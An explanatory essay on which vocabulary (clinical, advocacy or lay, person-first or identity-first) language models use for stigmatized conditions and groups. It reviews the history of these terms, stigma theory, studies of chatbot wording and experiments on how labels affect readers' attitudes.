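# Whose vocabulary a language model should use for stigmatized conditions and groups

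## The vocabularies a model chooses between

A large language model is the computer program that writes the text in a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. When someone asks a chatbot about addiction, autism, obesity, psychosis, HIV, homelessness or a criminal conviction, the answer has to name the condition and the people who live with it. English usually has several names for each. Doctors, campaigners and ordinary speakers disagree about which to use because these conditions carry stigma, a socially discrediting mark that leads others to stereotype, avoid or penalize the people who carry it.

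Suppose a woman tells a model that her brother drinks most of a bottle of vodka every day, and she asks what is wrong with him and what she can do. The model could answer that he may have alcohol use disorder, that the condition ranges from mild to severe, and that a doctor can assess him and discuss medication or counseling. It could answer that he is a person who drinks heavily, that whether to change is his decision, and that she might ask what he wants and help him stay safer in the meantime. Or it could answer that he sounds like an alcoholic, that he will have to admit it, and that he needs to quit, perhaps with Alcoholics Anonymous.

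"Alcohol use disorder" attributes a person's drinking to a health condition. People seldom blame someone for a disorder, or not in the same way, and clinicians treat disorders. "Person who drinks heavily" describes the behavior without giving a cause. It implies neither blame nor the excuse of illness, and it leaves treatment as an option the person may or may not want. The meaning of "alcoholic" varies more. Many people take it to mean someone weak-willed who is likely to stay that way, which invites blame. Members of Alcoholics Anonymous, though, call themselves alcoholics and mean that they have an illness that requires lifelong abstinence.

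The words don't strictly imply any of this. A doctor can prescribe medication to a man she calls an alcoholic, and all three answers should include the warning that someone who drinks this much can be in danger if he stops suddenly without medical help. A developer can therefore change a model's vocabulary without changing its advice, and anyone who wants to measure the effect of vocabulary alone has to compare answers that give the same advice.

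### Words and word order

Clinical vocabulary consists of the terms used by diagnostic manuals and health agencies, and it changes over time. MedlinePlus Magazine, a US government health publication, dates the move from "alcohol abuse" and "alcohol dependence" to "alcohol use disorder" to a 2013 revision of clinical guidelines, so a doctor who wrote "alcohol abuse" in 2010 was using the correct term for the time. Advocacy vocabulary consists of terms promoted by organizations of or for the people described, such as "person who uses drugs". Lay vocabulary consists of everyday words, including "alcoholic", "drinking problem" and insults. Some lay words are clinical terms that clinicians stopped using. "Moron" began in the early twentieth century as a psychologists' classification, and in 1963 the sociologist Erving Goffman, in *Stigma*, listed it with "cripple" as a word people used in daily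 talk without thinking of its original meaning.

Grammar is a separate choice. Person-first language names the person before the trait ("person with autism"). Identity-first language puts the trait first as an adjective ("autistic person"). A noun label uses one noun for the whole person ("an addict"). Style guides often fold noun labels into identity-first language. For example, the Mass General hospital library's summary of psychology's style rules lists "amputee" alongside "blind person". The two are worth keeping apart because, as the sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan point out in *On Stigma and its Public Health Implications*, people speak of someone *having* cancer or the flu but *being* a schizophrenic. The person with cancer remains one of "us" who has had bad luck, whereas the noun "schizophrenic" suggests a different type of human being.

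Terms from any vocabulary can take more than one of these forms. The noun "schizophrenic" comes from a clinical term, "person with a drinking problem" is lay and person-first, and "autistic person" is the form many autistic advocates promote. A revision can change the word, the word order, or both.

| Old wording | New wording | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| schizophrenic person | person with schizophrenia | word order only |
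| a schizophrenic | person with schizophrenia | noun label to person-first, same condition name |
| alcohol abuse | alcohol use disorder | the word only |
| substance abuser | person with a substance use disorder | the word and the grammar |

Official advice tends to treat person-first wording and clinical vocabulary as one change. Under the heading of person-first language, MedlinePlus recommends "person with alcohol use disorder" instead of "alcoholic", which also replaces a lay word with a clinical term. If readers then think better of the person described, the cause could be "disorder", "person with", or the absence of "alcoholic". Experiments on wording differ in which of these they varied, and a result about "abuser" is not evidence about word order in "schizophrenic person".

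### Where person-first language came from

An early academic version of the idea appears in the rehabilitation psychologist Beatrice Wright's 1960 textbook *Physical Disability*, which urged writers to prefer expressions that separate a physical trait from the whole person. It became a political demand when people with intellectual disabilities began to organize. In the late 1960s Bengt Nirje, the director of a Swedish disability association, set up a club whose disabled members made their own decisions, including mistakes. England held a conference along the same lines in 1972, and British Columbia held one in 1973. Several people from Oregon went to the Canadian conference, noticed that the non-disabled advisers did much of the talking, and planned their own. According to the State of Minnesota's *We are people first*, one man at a planning meeting spoke about the label "mentally retarded"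 and said, "I want to be known as a person first!"

The new organization took the name People First. Valerie Schaaf, then in her early twenties, opened its first convention on the Oregon coast on October 12, 1974. Attendance was more than 500 according to a history quoted by Oregon State University Libraries, or nearly 600 according to Minnesota's history. The members had to contend with parents as well as doctors. Gunnar Dybwad, a veteran of the field, recalled in an interview on the Minnesota site that the national parents' association had titled one of its early leaflets *We Speak for Them*.

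AIDS activists arrived at the same construction in June 1983, when about a dozen gay men with the disease met at a health conference in Denver. Their statement, the People with AIDS advisory committee's *The Denver Principles* (1983), condemned the label "victims" because it implies defeat, and accepted "patients" only for some occasions because it implies passivity and dependence. They called themselves "people with AIDS". This was a change of word as much as of order, since the men were getting rid of "victim". amfAR's *Forty Years Since the Denver Principles* describes person-first language as standard practice today across many fields of health care. (amfAR is an AIDS research foundation that one of the Denver men helped to start.)

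Government offices meanwhile made the preference a rule. On May 4, 1993, the civil rights office of the US Department of Education sent its senior staff a memorandum telling them to write "people who are blind" instead of "blind people" and "a student with dyslexia" instead of "a dyslexic student". The memorandum annoyed Kenneth Jernigan of the National Federation of the Blind, an organization of blind people. Jernigan (1993) reprinted it in full in *The Pitfalls of Political Correctness*, along with the resolution that the Federation's convention passed in reply that July.

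The resolution is narrower than its reputation suggests. The Federation considered "people who are blind" harmless in ordinary speech, but objected to the doctrine that "person" must always come before "blind", which it called "totally unacceptable and pernicious". The members argued that nobody insists on "a person who is intelligent" and that bankers don't mind being called bankers, so a speaker needs to put "person" first only if blindness is something to be ashamed of. In 2024 the Federation asked news organizations to replace "visually impaired" with "blind". Mitchell (2025) circulated that resolution on a mailing list for blind readers, in *resolutions associated with our philosophy discussions today*. A companion resolution recommended "blind and low vision" for groups whose members have varying degrees of sight.

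Deaf and autistic writers also raised objections. Many Deaf people, who capitalize the word to name a culture, reject both "hearing impaired" and "person who is deaf". Jim Sinclair, a co-founder of Autism Network International, wrote in a widely circulated essay that "person with autism" implies that autism can be separated from the person, and compared the phrase to calling a parent a "person with offspring". Sinclair thought the phrase also suggests that autism is too bad to be consistent with being a person.

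In 2015, the American Psychological Association, whose style manual governs much academic writing, still advocated person-first language. That year, the psychologists Dunn and Andrews argued in *Person-first and identity-first language* that their colleagues should use identity-first language as well. The seventh edition of the Association's manual now lets writers use either form or mix them, unless they know that a group clearly prefers one, according to WMU's *APA 7 Bias Free Language Guidelines* (2025). Journalism guidance has also loosened. The Associated Press stylebook accepts both forms, according to Symmetry's *Writing about aging and disability*, and the disability style guide at Arizona State University's Cronkite School dropped its person-first default after many disabled people objected to it.

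The language of addiction has not changed in this way. MedlinePlus still describes person-first language as usually the best option, while advising readers to let people choose how others describe them. An instruction to "use advocacy vocabulary" therefore does not specify whether to put the person or the condition first, because the self-advocates of 1974 and the Federation would have wanted different forms. Finding out what most people with a condition prefer also requires surveys, because a resolution does not show this.

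### Stigma and self-stigma

The man in Oregon felt that people saw a label instead of the person, while the Federation felt that avoiding the label confirmed there was something to be ashamed of. Both were making claims about how a word contributes to stigma, which sociologists have argued about since Goffman.

Goffman took the term "stigma" from the Greeks, who cut or burned signs into the bodies of slaves, criminals and traitors. He defined a stigma as an attribute that is "deeply discrediting", but added that the subject needs "a language of relationships, not attributes". The same trait can discredit one person and leave another untouched, depending on the stereotype it is linked to. A middle-class boy walks into a public library without a thought, but a professional criminal whom Goffman quotes used to look over his shoulder first, in case anyone he knew saw him go in. Goffman grouped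 mental disorder, imprisonment, addiction and alcoholism (with homosexuality and unemployment) as "blemishes of individual character", which people infer from someone's known record and attribute to weak will, dishonesty and similar failings. The brother's stigma is of this kind. In Goffman's terms, he is "discreditable" until his neighbors find out and "discredited" afterward.

Link and Phelan (2001), in *Conceptualizing Stigma*, describe stigma as a sequence of social events. People label a difference, tie the label to a stereotype, and separate "us" from "them", and the labeled people then lose status and face discrimination. This process depends on power. Psychiatric patients may call certain staff "pill pushers", think them cold and arrogant, and avoid them, but the staff do not become a stigmatized group, because the patients have no say over anyone's job or housing. Link and Phelan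 also prefer "label" to "attribute", "condition" or "mark", because those words locate the stigmatized difference in the person. A label is attached by other people and may be false, as it was for women called witches. On this account, a better term affects the labeling, and perhaps the stereotype and the separation, but it does not by itself change who gets a job or an apartment, so we should expect only limited effects from a chatbot's choice of term.

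Self-stigma is a person's acceptance of the public's negative beliefs about their own condition or group. Goffman had already described how this happens. The stigmatized person usually holds the same beliefs as everyone else, and so comes to agree, if only for moments, that he falls short. The psychologist Patrick Corrigan later divided the process into stages, which *Measuring the paradox of self-stigma* illustrates. A person is aware of the stereotype, agrees with it ("People with mental illness are weak") and applies it ("I am a weak person because of my mental illness"). Harm comes only when the person applies it. *Dignity in mental health care* describes the effects as fear of oneself, withdrawal from others, and a loss of self-esteem and of confidence in one's own abilities. The brother could stop at any stage. He may know what people think of drunks and consider them wrong. Fear of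 other people's opinion can also keep someone without self-stigma from getting help. MedlinePlus cites an estimate that 16% of people with substance use disorders did not seek treatment in 2023 because they worried about what their community would think. Labeling theory, the sociological view that publicly classifying a person as deviant or ill changes how others treat them and how they live, concerns both self-stigma and the fear of other people's opinion.

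### How a language model arrives at a word

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. After "Your brother may have", likely continuations might be "alcohol use disorder" or "a drinking problem", while after "Your brother may be", a likely one might be "an alcoholic". The opening of the sentence therefore partly determines the grammatical form of the term that follows. Because of the randomness, the same question can produce "alcoholic" one time and "alcohol use disorder" the next.

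The probabilities come from training. Developers first adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit a very large body of existing text. That text includes government leaflets, activists' statements and decades of newspapers, so the model can reproduce any of the three vocabularies. Developers then train it further on sample answers and on judgments about which of two answers is better. If the people who write the samples or make the judgments favor "person with alcohol use disorder", that phrase becomes more probable, even if the company never adopted a policy on it.

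Everything already in the conversation also affects which words the model is likely to use. That includes the system prompt, which contains instructions that the operator (the organization offering the chatbot) places before the user's first message and that the user normally doesn't see. An addiction clinic could use it to ask for the terms in the current diagnostic manual, and a drug users' organization could ask for "people who use drugs". Such an instruction makes the requested terms more likely, but the model can still use the unwanted ones.

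The user's own words also influence which term the model uses. If the sister writes "alcoholic" and the model writes "alcoholic" back, it is mirroring, or reusing a term the user has just used. In the example, she mentioned only the vodka and named no condition. If the operator has given no instruction either, the model uses its default wording, which comes from the developer's training.

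## What models say when nobody tells them which words to use

Most tests of models' wording don't show which words a model uses by default, because the questions already name the condition. If someone asks about "alcoholics" and the model writes "alcoholics" back, it may be copying the word, or it might have used it anyway. A question like the sister's, which mentions only the vodka, would show what the model says unprompted.

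### Repeating the user's word

Hackl ran an early test of this kind on ChatGPT. According to de Vries and Schaub's summary in *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions* (2026), models often use person-first language for conditions such as depression but do so much less reliably for addiction. The test is now dated, since Hackl used a free ChatGPT account in 2023, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

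Hackl began with phrases that style guides, including the British National Health Service's, tell writers to avoid, such as "diabetic patients" and "mental patients". Each phrase went into 7 to 10 short questions, for instance whether mental patients need a special diet. Hackl put every question to ChatGPT in a new chat, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones, and counted how often the answers repeated the phrase and how often they replaced it with a person-first one. The Person-First Index is the number of replacements as a percentage of both:

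Person-First Index = 100 × replacements ÷ (replacements + repetitions)

If the answers about alcoholic patients contained that phrase 14 times and "patients with alcohol use disorder" 6 times, the index would be 100 × 6 ÷ 20, or 30%.

| Wording in the question | Person-First Index |
|---|---|
| "schizophrenic patients", "bipolar patients", "retarded child" | at or near 100% |
| "HIV-people", "epileptic people" | near 100% |
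| "HIV-patients", "epileptic patients" | below 60% |
| phrases about addiction and obesity | about 30% |
| "cancer patients" | 0% |
| "patients with cancer" | 100% |

The two cancer rows show mirroring most clearly. GPT-3.5 always used whichever term was in the question, "cancer patients" or "patients with cancer". It replaced "retarded child", and sometimes added that the word was outdated and offensive. It also replaced "mental patients" when Hackl asked it only to correct the English in a text. So GPT-3.5 dropped terms that most people now hear as insults and kept terms that doctors still use every day. Terms for addiction and obesity fell in between, although style guides object to "alcoholic patient" about as firmly as to "schizophrenic patient".

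The difference between "patients" and "people" is odd, since neither word is stigmatizing. Hackl suggested that "patients" steers the model toward the language of medical sources and "people" toward the language of general sources. This explanation fits how language models work, but Hackl did not test it.

The index measures how well a model resists mirroring, because every question contained a phrase from the list. A score of 0% for "cancer patients" does not show what GPT-3.5 would have written if the user had described a tumor without naming the condition. The index also counts person-first wording as correct, so a model that answered every question about autism with "autistic people", as many autistic advocates ask, would score zero. It gives full credit for replacing "retarded child" with "child with intellectual disabilities", which changes the word as well as the word order. With only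 7 to 10 answers per phrase, the index can distinguish 0% from 100%, but a difference of ten points between two phrases could easily be chance.

Later work on ordinary conversation suggests that chat models generally mirror their users. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) examines conversations in eight languages from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. On several measures of word choice, the models moved toward the user's language more than users moved toward the model's. The users adapted about as much as people do when they talk to each other, so the models adapted more than people usually do. In *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* (2025), models also drifted toward a partner's sentence structures without being instructed to.

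Some of this resemblance may be coincidence. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) reports that chat models' sentence structures overlap with the previous speaker's more than humans' do, but that the models show no more "conditional reuse" than humans. Part of the overlap may therefore come from structures the models would have used anyway. Similarly, a model that answers a question about "alcoholics" with the word "alcoholics" might have used that word even if the question had not.

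None of these three studies looked specifically at stigmatized terms. The evidence on those terms comes from Hackl's cancer questions and from a larger test of addiction wording by Wang and colleagues. De Vries and Schaub report that in the larger test, labels such as "addict" and "alcoholic" appeared especially when the user's question contained them. Both tests used models from 2024 or earlier. Current models probably still mirror such terms to some degree, but the rates may have changed.

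### Addiction terms, with and without an instruction

In a study published in July 2025, Yichen Wang and colleagues put 60 questions about alcohol, drugs and alcohol-related liver disease to 14 models, and physicians checked the answers for stigmatizing terms. Such language appeared in 35.4% of the answers, according to *Study Finds Large Language Models (LLMs) Use Stigmatizing Language*, a summary from Mass General Brigham, the hospital system that ran the study. All 14 models used it, some more than others.

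*Unmasking AI Bias*, a doctor's article for an addiction-treatment referral site, describes the method in more detail (Walter, 2025). The models answered 20 questions on each of the three topics. Two physicians scored every answer against guidance from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse and the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, and a third physician settled disagreements. The models were the versions available in mid-September 2024, so these results also describe an earlier generation.

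An answer counted as stigmatizing if it contained even one listed term, and the terms varied widely. The most common included "alcohol abuse", a former clinical term, and "alcoholic cirrhosis", the name many doctors learned for a liver disease. Others were labels for people ("addict", "alcoholic") and the words "clean" and "dirty" for drug test results. Careful advice about "alcoholic cirrhosis" would count toward the 35.4% just as much as an answer that called someone's urine "dirty". So would an answer that repeated the word "alcoholic" to a member of Alcoholics Anonymous who had just used it for himself.

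The researchers then asked again with an instruction in the prompt that, according to Walter, listed terms to avoid and terms to prefer. The share of answers with stigmatizing language fell to 6.3%, and every model improved. If each model answered each question once, each round had 840 answers, and the number with a listed term fell from about 297 to about 53.

Mass General Brigham describes this as an 88% reduction in the likelihood of stigmatizing language. The share of answers actually fell by 82%:

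(35.4 − 6.3) ÷ 35.4 = 0.82

The figure of 88% matches the fall in the odds, which are the answers with a listed term divided by the answers without one. The odds were 35.4 ÷ 64.6, or 0.548, before the instruction and 6.3 ÷ 93.7, or 0.067, after it:

1 − (0.067 ÷ 0.548) = 0.88

The 88% figure is correct, but it describes a fall in the odds, a measure statisticians often use. Most people will take "88% less likely" to mean that the share of answers with a listed term fell by 88%, which would have left 4.2%. The actual share was about 6%.

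This is the strongest evidence that an operator can change a model's wording, because the models and the questions stayed the same and only the instruction changed. It is weaker evidence that the instruction made the answers less stigmatizing. The terms in the instruction probably came from the same guidance that the physicians used for scoring. If so, the researchers told the models which words would be scored as stigmatizing, and the 6.3% is the rate at which models used those words despite an explicit ban. Instructions also don't remove every effect that stigmatizing words have on a model. In *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), a single stigmatizing sentence in a patient's notes altered models' clinical decisions, and instructions in the prompt did not sufficiently correct this.

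Longer answers in Wang's test were more likely to contain stigmatizing language. Walter gives a rate of about 2.5 terms per 1,000 words and attributes the pattern to longer answers having more chances to include one. A rough calculation supports that explanation. If terms occurred independently at that rate, a 100-word answer would have a 22% chance of containing at least one and a 400-word answer a 63% chance, even though the model chose its words the same way. The real difference would be smaller, because a model that has written "alcoholic" once tends to write it again. A developer could therefore improve a model's score on this kind of test by shortening its answers, so a comparison of two models should include the rate per 1,000 words as well as the share of answers that contain stigmatizing terms.

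### What training contributes

Researchers have direct evidence that instructions and questions affect a model's wording, because they can change either one and ask the same model again. The effect of training is harder to isolate. Researchers would need to compare two versions of a model that differ only in their training text, or the same model before and after developers train it on human judgments. The companies behind the main chatbots rarely release either, so most explanations of default wording are inferences from the finished model.

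The first inference is that models favor terms that are common in their training text. Wang's test offers some support, since questions about alcohol-related liver disease were more than twice as likely as questions about alcohol use disorder to produce stigmatizing terms. Liver specialists' own writing has a similar bias. For *Stigmatizing Language for Alcohol Use Disorder and Liver Disease*, two reviewers read the websites of US liver transplant centers and of addiction psychiatry departments at the same institutions. Of the 82 transplant sites that described these conditions, 72 used "alcoholism", "alcoholic" or "alcohol abuse", compared with 18 of the 39 psychiatry sites. A model trained on pages like these would probably learn to write "alcoholic cirrhosis" in answers about livers. But nobody has shown that these pages were in the training text, or that a model trained without them would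 write differently.

*Intersectional Inquiry, on the Ground and in the Algorithm* (2023), a study of older models, shows a clearer trace of training text. The word "disabled", without a noun such as "person" after it, consistently brought up equipment such as hard drives, which the paper attributes to the large amount of technical writing in the training text. The paper also notes that training text leans toward historical and mainstream usage, while the terms that groups prefer for themselves keep changing. A model that learned mostly from old text would therefore lag behind the terms those groups currently prefer.

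Frequency cannot be the whole explanation, though. Hackl searched a database of research papers and found "mental patient(s)" in 485 titles from 2018 to 2023, against 70 for "alcoholic patient(s)". If frequency alone mattered, GPT-3.5 should have replaced "mental patients" less often than addiction phrases. Instead it replaced "mental patients" almost every time and addiction phrases about 30% of the time. The comparison is crude, because paper titles are a tiny part of a model's training data. Still, something other than raw frequency seems to have led GPT-3.5 to treat "mental patients" as offensive and addiction phrases as acceptable.

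The likely source of these word choices is the later stage of training, on human judgments. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) examines a harmless example, chatbots' overuse of words like "delve". Its results suggest that models overuse such words because the people who judged their answers preferred them, even though many users find them irritating. The paper concludes that whether this is a fault depends on whose word preferences a model should reflect. It adds that the workers who judge answers are often underpaid and stressed, and that developers reveal little about the process.

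Raters may have shaped the names of illnesses in the same way, if "schizophrenic patients" struck them as rude and "cancer patients" did not. This would explain the pattern in Hackl's table rather well, but it is a guess, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-3.5's raters saw or what instructions they had.

In *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that this stage of training teaches models to favor the majority's idea of acceptable language over the frustration, dark humor and criticism of institutions in autistic people's own writing. They asked ten small models to rewrite Reddit sentences about autism twice, once as an autistic person writing for autistic people and once as a non-autistic person writing for non-autistic people. Most models produced nearly the same text both times. Mistral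 NeMo often printed only the heading for its rewrite when asked to write as an autistic person, but gave a coherent paraphrase when asked to write as a non-autistic one.

The comparison does not establish what caused this striking failure, because Rizvi and colleagues used finished models that differ in much more than their alignment training. The largest had 20 billion parameters, which is small next to the models behind the main chatbots. The two kinds of rewrite also differed little in how many of the original words they kept, by an average of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The results are a reason to doubt that polite wording and faithful wording are the same thing, but they are weak evidence of which term for autism a leading chatbot would choose.

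### Newer models and other conditions

Two groups of researchers in China tested 2026 models on infections that carry stigma. In *Toward safer digital sexual health communication*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 30 questions about sexually transmitted infections, each twice, and collected 180 answers. Two specialists in skin and sexually transmitted diseases rated every answer from 1 to 5 on six criteria, without knowing which model had written it. One criterion was "destigmatization", defined as non-judgmental, person-first and culturally sensitive language.

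DeepSeek had a median score of 4.5, and GPT-5.4 and Kimi each had a median of 4. GPT-5.4 did worse than Kimi overall, though, because the middle half of its scores ran from 3.75 to 4, while Kimi's ran from 4 to 4.88. In the main statistical analysis, GPT-5.4 scored 0.38 points below DeepSeek and 0.32 below Kimi. These are modest differences between models that mostly scored well, and the researchers warn against reading them as a contrast between Chinese and Western models. DeepSeek's answers were also the least accurate of the three, so an operator who chose it for its tone would have given up some accuracy.

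Longer answers scored better for destigmatization in this test, with a correlation of 0.41 between score and word count, although part of that reflects differences between the models. This is compatible with Wang's seemingly opposite result because the two teams measured different things. Wang's physicians looked for listed terms, which a longer answer has more chances to use. Zhang's specialists gave an overall impression, and a longer answer has room to say that an infection is common and that nobody needs to feel ashamed. An answer that reassured the reader at length but called a negative test result "clean" would fail Wang's test and might do well in Zhang's.

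A destigmatization score also doesn't show which words a model used. An answer might get a 4 for a slightly cold tone, identity-first wording or an assumption about the reader's partner, and an operator who wanted to fix the problem would need to know which. The choice of terms was also fairly easy, because the questions used ordinary disease names, such as syphilis and chlamydia, and one used "men who have sex with men", a public health term that a model only had to repeat. Zhang and colleagues told every model to act as a helpful medical information assistant, an instruction that contained no preferred terms but may well have encouraged clinical vocabulary.

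Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese large language models for HIV/AIDS health information*, typed 50 Chinese-language questions about HIV into the public websites of five Chinese models, without any instruction. Three trained raters scored the answers on several scales, including one for "caring", which covered avoiding judgmental or depersonalizing language. Every model's median score for caring was 3 out of 5, while the four general-purpose models averaged above 4.5 for accuracy. The researchers mention one instance of implicitly stigmatizing language, from HuatuoGPT-II, a model built for medicine. It also had the lowest scores for caring and accuracy, so specializing in medicine does not guarantee better wording.

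Comparing that single instance with Wang's 35.4% does not show that Chinese models, or newer ones, have solved the problem. Gu's raters did not search for a list of terms, and a caring score of 3 can mean that an answer was correct but impersonal. The languages also differ. Chinese normally puts a description before the noun it describes, so the English rule about putting the person first does not carry over, and a Chinese test has to judge the terms themselves.

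Tests of what chatbots tell people about autism have paid less attention to terminology. *Autism-Related Information on Websites and General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (2026) tested five chatbots in English and Romanian in mid-2025 and scored their answers for accuracy and completeness against a list of 24 points a parent should know. An answer could have earned full marks whether it used "autistic person", "person with autism" or "autism sufferer". Obesity appears only in Hackl's test from 2023, and none of these studies covers homelessness or a criminal conviction. To find out which terms a model uses for those two, a developer would have to run a wording audit, which means giving the model a fixed set of prompts and counting the terms in its answers.

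### Who decided which words were right

Clinicians or health researchers set the standard in almost all of this work. Wang's physicians applied guidance from two federal agencies whose own names contain "abuse" and "alcoholism". Zhang's team wrote a scoring guide and had two doctors apply it, and no patients helped choose the questions or judge the answers. Gu's raters were HIV experts. Hackl used lists from health services and medical editors. An operator can use these studies to learn whether a model follows professional advice on language, but not how its answers would strike someone with HIV or a drinking problem.

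This affects the results, because different answers would fail under a different list. Mass General Brigham's list recommends replacing "addict" with "person with substance use disorder". A drug users' organization might mark that phrase as a mistake when it describes someone who takes drugs at weekends and has no disorder, and prefer "person who uses drugs". A model could follow Wang's instruction perfectly and still do badly in the organization's own audit. Wang's team recognized part of the problem and recommended that future studies involve patients and their families in refining the definition of stigmatizing language. De Vries and Schaub want people with experience of substance use to take part from the design stage onward.

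In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) of Microsoft show what such a test might look like. They held workshops with more than 100 disabled people to find out how chatbots had failed them, and the disabled contributors could veto any category of harm they did not find meaningful. Evaluators with experience of disability then judged 525 answers from three models, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4.

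Of the 175 prompts, 18 contained contested terms for disability. The evaluators considered prompts about terminology fairly harmless, giving them an average severity of 1.6 on a five-point scale, against 3.83 for prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Even so, 18.8% of the answers to the terminology prompts were harmful. If that figure refers to the 18 disability prompts, it is rough, because it is based on at most 54 answers. It also includes any harmful answer to a question about language, not only answers that use a bad term. The evaluators judged that half of the 18 prompts concerned a term whose acceptability depends on the region. "Handicapped", for example, is official vocabulary in French and offensive in English, so an audit that translated its word list from one language to the other would penalize acceptable answers.

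The people being described did not agree on a single standard. The two evaluators assigned to each answer in *DisaBench* disagreed about 27% of the time over whether it was harmful. They agreed least about pity and about whether an answer had wrongly ignored someone's disability. Rizvi and colleagues asked two autistic adults which of 100 sentences about autism were ableist, and the two disagreed on 52 of them. Zhang's two doctors gave identical destigmatization scores to 92% of the answers, as expected of people with the same training and scoring guide. Their agreement shows that they applied the guide consistently, not that patients would have given the same scores. The disagreements among disabled and autistic evaluators suggest that patients would often have disagreed with one another as well.

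## How a change of wording affects readers

The physicians who counted "alcoholic" against a chatbot assumed that the word does some harm. One kind of harm, the effect on what other people think, is fairly easy to test. Researchers write two versions of a vignette, a short description of an invented person, that differ only in the term for the person's condition. They give each version to a random half of their participants and ask everyone the same questions, such as whether they would want this person as a neighbor. Because the halves are random, a difference in answers too large to be chance must come from the wording.

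Researchers often express the size of the difference as Cohen's d. This is the gap between the two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Even with a medium effect, the two groups' answers overlap a great deal. If d is 0.4 and you pick one person at random from each group, the person who read the worse term will give the harsher answer about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording made no difference.

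The experiments' results conflict, partly because some experiments changed both the word and the grammar while others changed only the grammar. Effects are more common when the word changes too, though some of those experiments found no effect and some grammar-only experiments did find one.

### Addiction

In *Does it matter how we refer to individuals with substance-related conditions?*, Kelly and Westerhoff (2010) gave 516 clinicians at two mental health conferences a vignette whose character was either "a substance abuser" or had "a substance use disorder". About two-thirds of the clinicians held doctorates. They rated their agreement with statements that formed three scales, covering blame and punishment, the threat the character posed to others, and whether the character was a victim who needed treatment.

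Clinicians who read "substance abuser" agreed more that the character was personally to blame and that punitive measures were appropriate. Tomlin, Mitisheva and colleagues (2026), in *The value of person-first language in forensic mental health services*, describe the effects in this experiment and a companion study as small to medium. On the other two scales, the wording did not make clinicians see the character as more dangerous or less in need of treatment. The treatment scale was the least reliable of the three, which makes a small effect on it harder to detect.

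People may also have reactions that they don't admit to in a questionnaire. To measure these, Ashford, Brown and Curtis (2019), in *Abusing Addiction*, used a computer task. Words appear on a screen one at a time, and the participant has to press the space bar for words that belong to either of two target categories, with well under a second to decide. In one round the targets are "substance abuser" and bad words, and in another they are "substance abuser" and good words. Someone who sorts more accurately when "substance abuser" goes with the bad words presumably associates the two. The score for accuracy is d′ ("d-prime"), which is not the same as Cohen's d:

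d′ = z(share of target words pressed) − z(share of other words pressed by mistake)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who presses for 84% of the targets and 16% of the other words scores 1 − (−1), or 2, while someone who presses at random scores 0.

In a study by Ashford and colleagues, participants associated "substance abuser" with bad words more strongly than "person with a substance use disorder". *Does attitude importance moderate the effects of person-first language?* (Schumann and Zohny, 2025) reports the difference as d = 0.39. However, the sample was very small and unusual. Ashford and colleagues recruited 44 people through social media groups about addiction and could use the scores of only 37. Nearly three-quarters of the 44 considered themselves in recovery.

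*Substance use, recovery, and linguistics* reports a larger follow-up, for which Ashford, Brown and Curtis recruited 1,288 volunteers from an American health research registry. "Substance abuser" had an association score of 2.17 with bad words and 1.22 with good words, a gap of 0.95. The gap was 0.53 for "person with a substance use disorder", 0.89 for "alcoholic" and 0.41 for "person with an alcohol use disorder". The recommended terms roughly halved the negative association. However, participants sorted the old and new terms in the same task, where it is easy to notice which is more polite, while someone reading a chatbot's answer usually sees only one of them.

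Three of the pairs in the follow-up did not refer to a person, so they test the effect of word choice separately from person-first grammar. "Recurrence of use" was linked as strongly as "relapse" with bad words, but more strongly with good words. "Pharmacotherapy" was linked more strongly with good words than "medication-assisted treatment" was. "Medication-assisted recovery" was linked slightly more strongly with good words than "long-term recovery" was, although the researchers had expected it to do worse. Changing a word can evidently matter even without person-first grammar, at least in a task this sensitive.

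The same volunteers also read a vignette about Mary, a college graduate who lives with her family and works at a local store. They then answered questions about social distance, or how close they would let her come in roles such as relative, neighbor or co-worker. The recommended terms made no significant difference. Compared with readers of a version that did not mention drugs, those who read that Mary was an "opioid addict" scored 0.88 points lower on a scale from −7 to 7, and those who read that she was a "person with an opioid use disorder" scored 1.15 points lower.

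Ashford and colleagues suspected that their groups were too small, at about 54 people per vignette, and that the scale was too crude. For example, one item is whether Mary should be allowed to visit the country. The addiction, and everything else readers learned about Mary, may also have mattered more than the label. If so, a chatbot's choice of term should have little effect on what the sister thinks of her brother, because she has known him all her life.

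### Criminal convictions

*People First* (Elderbroom, Rose and Towns, 2021) reports two surveys that FWD.us, an advocacy group that campaigns for criminal justice reform, ran with a polling firm. Each survey had 1,400 American adults. Half saw labels such as "felon" and "inmate", and half saw phrases such as "person with a felony conviction" and "people in prison".

In one question, people chose which of six descriptions they most associated with the term. Among those who saw "felon", 68% chose "dangerous", "scary" or "serious criminal", compared with 50% of those who saw "person with a felony conviction". The rest of each group chose "needs rehabilitation", "made a mistake" or "redeemable". The groups were large enough that chance doesn't explain the 18-point gap.

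The choice was rather artificial, however, because respondents could not answer that it depends on the felony. When the survey let people use their own words, some gave that answer about a "person with a felony conviction". One said the phrase "doesn't let you know the individual circumstances". "Felon" made people think of murder, robbery and gangs. The two groups may therefore have been picturing different people, rather than judging the same person more or less harshly.

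Some of the other pairs also differ in literal meaning. The share of readers choosing negative descriptions was 77% for "habitual offender" and 57% for "person with prior convictions", but a man with two convictions from his twenties has prior convictions without being a habitual offender. Part of the drop could come from leaving out the fact that the offending is habitual, which is a problem for anyone who wants a model to replace the first term with the second.

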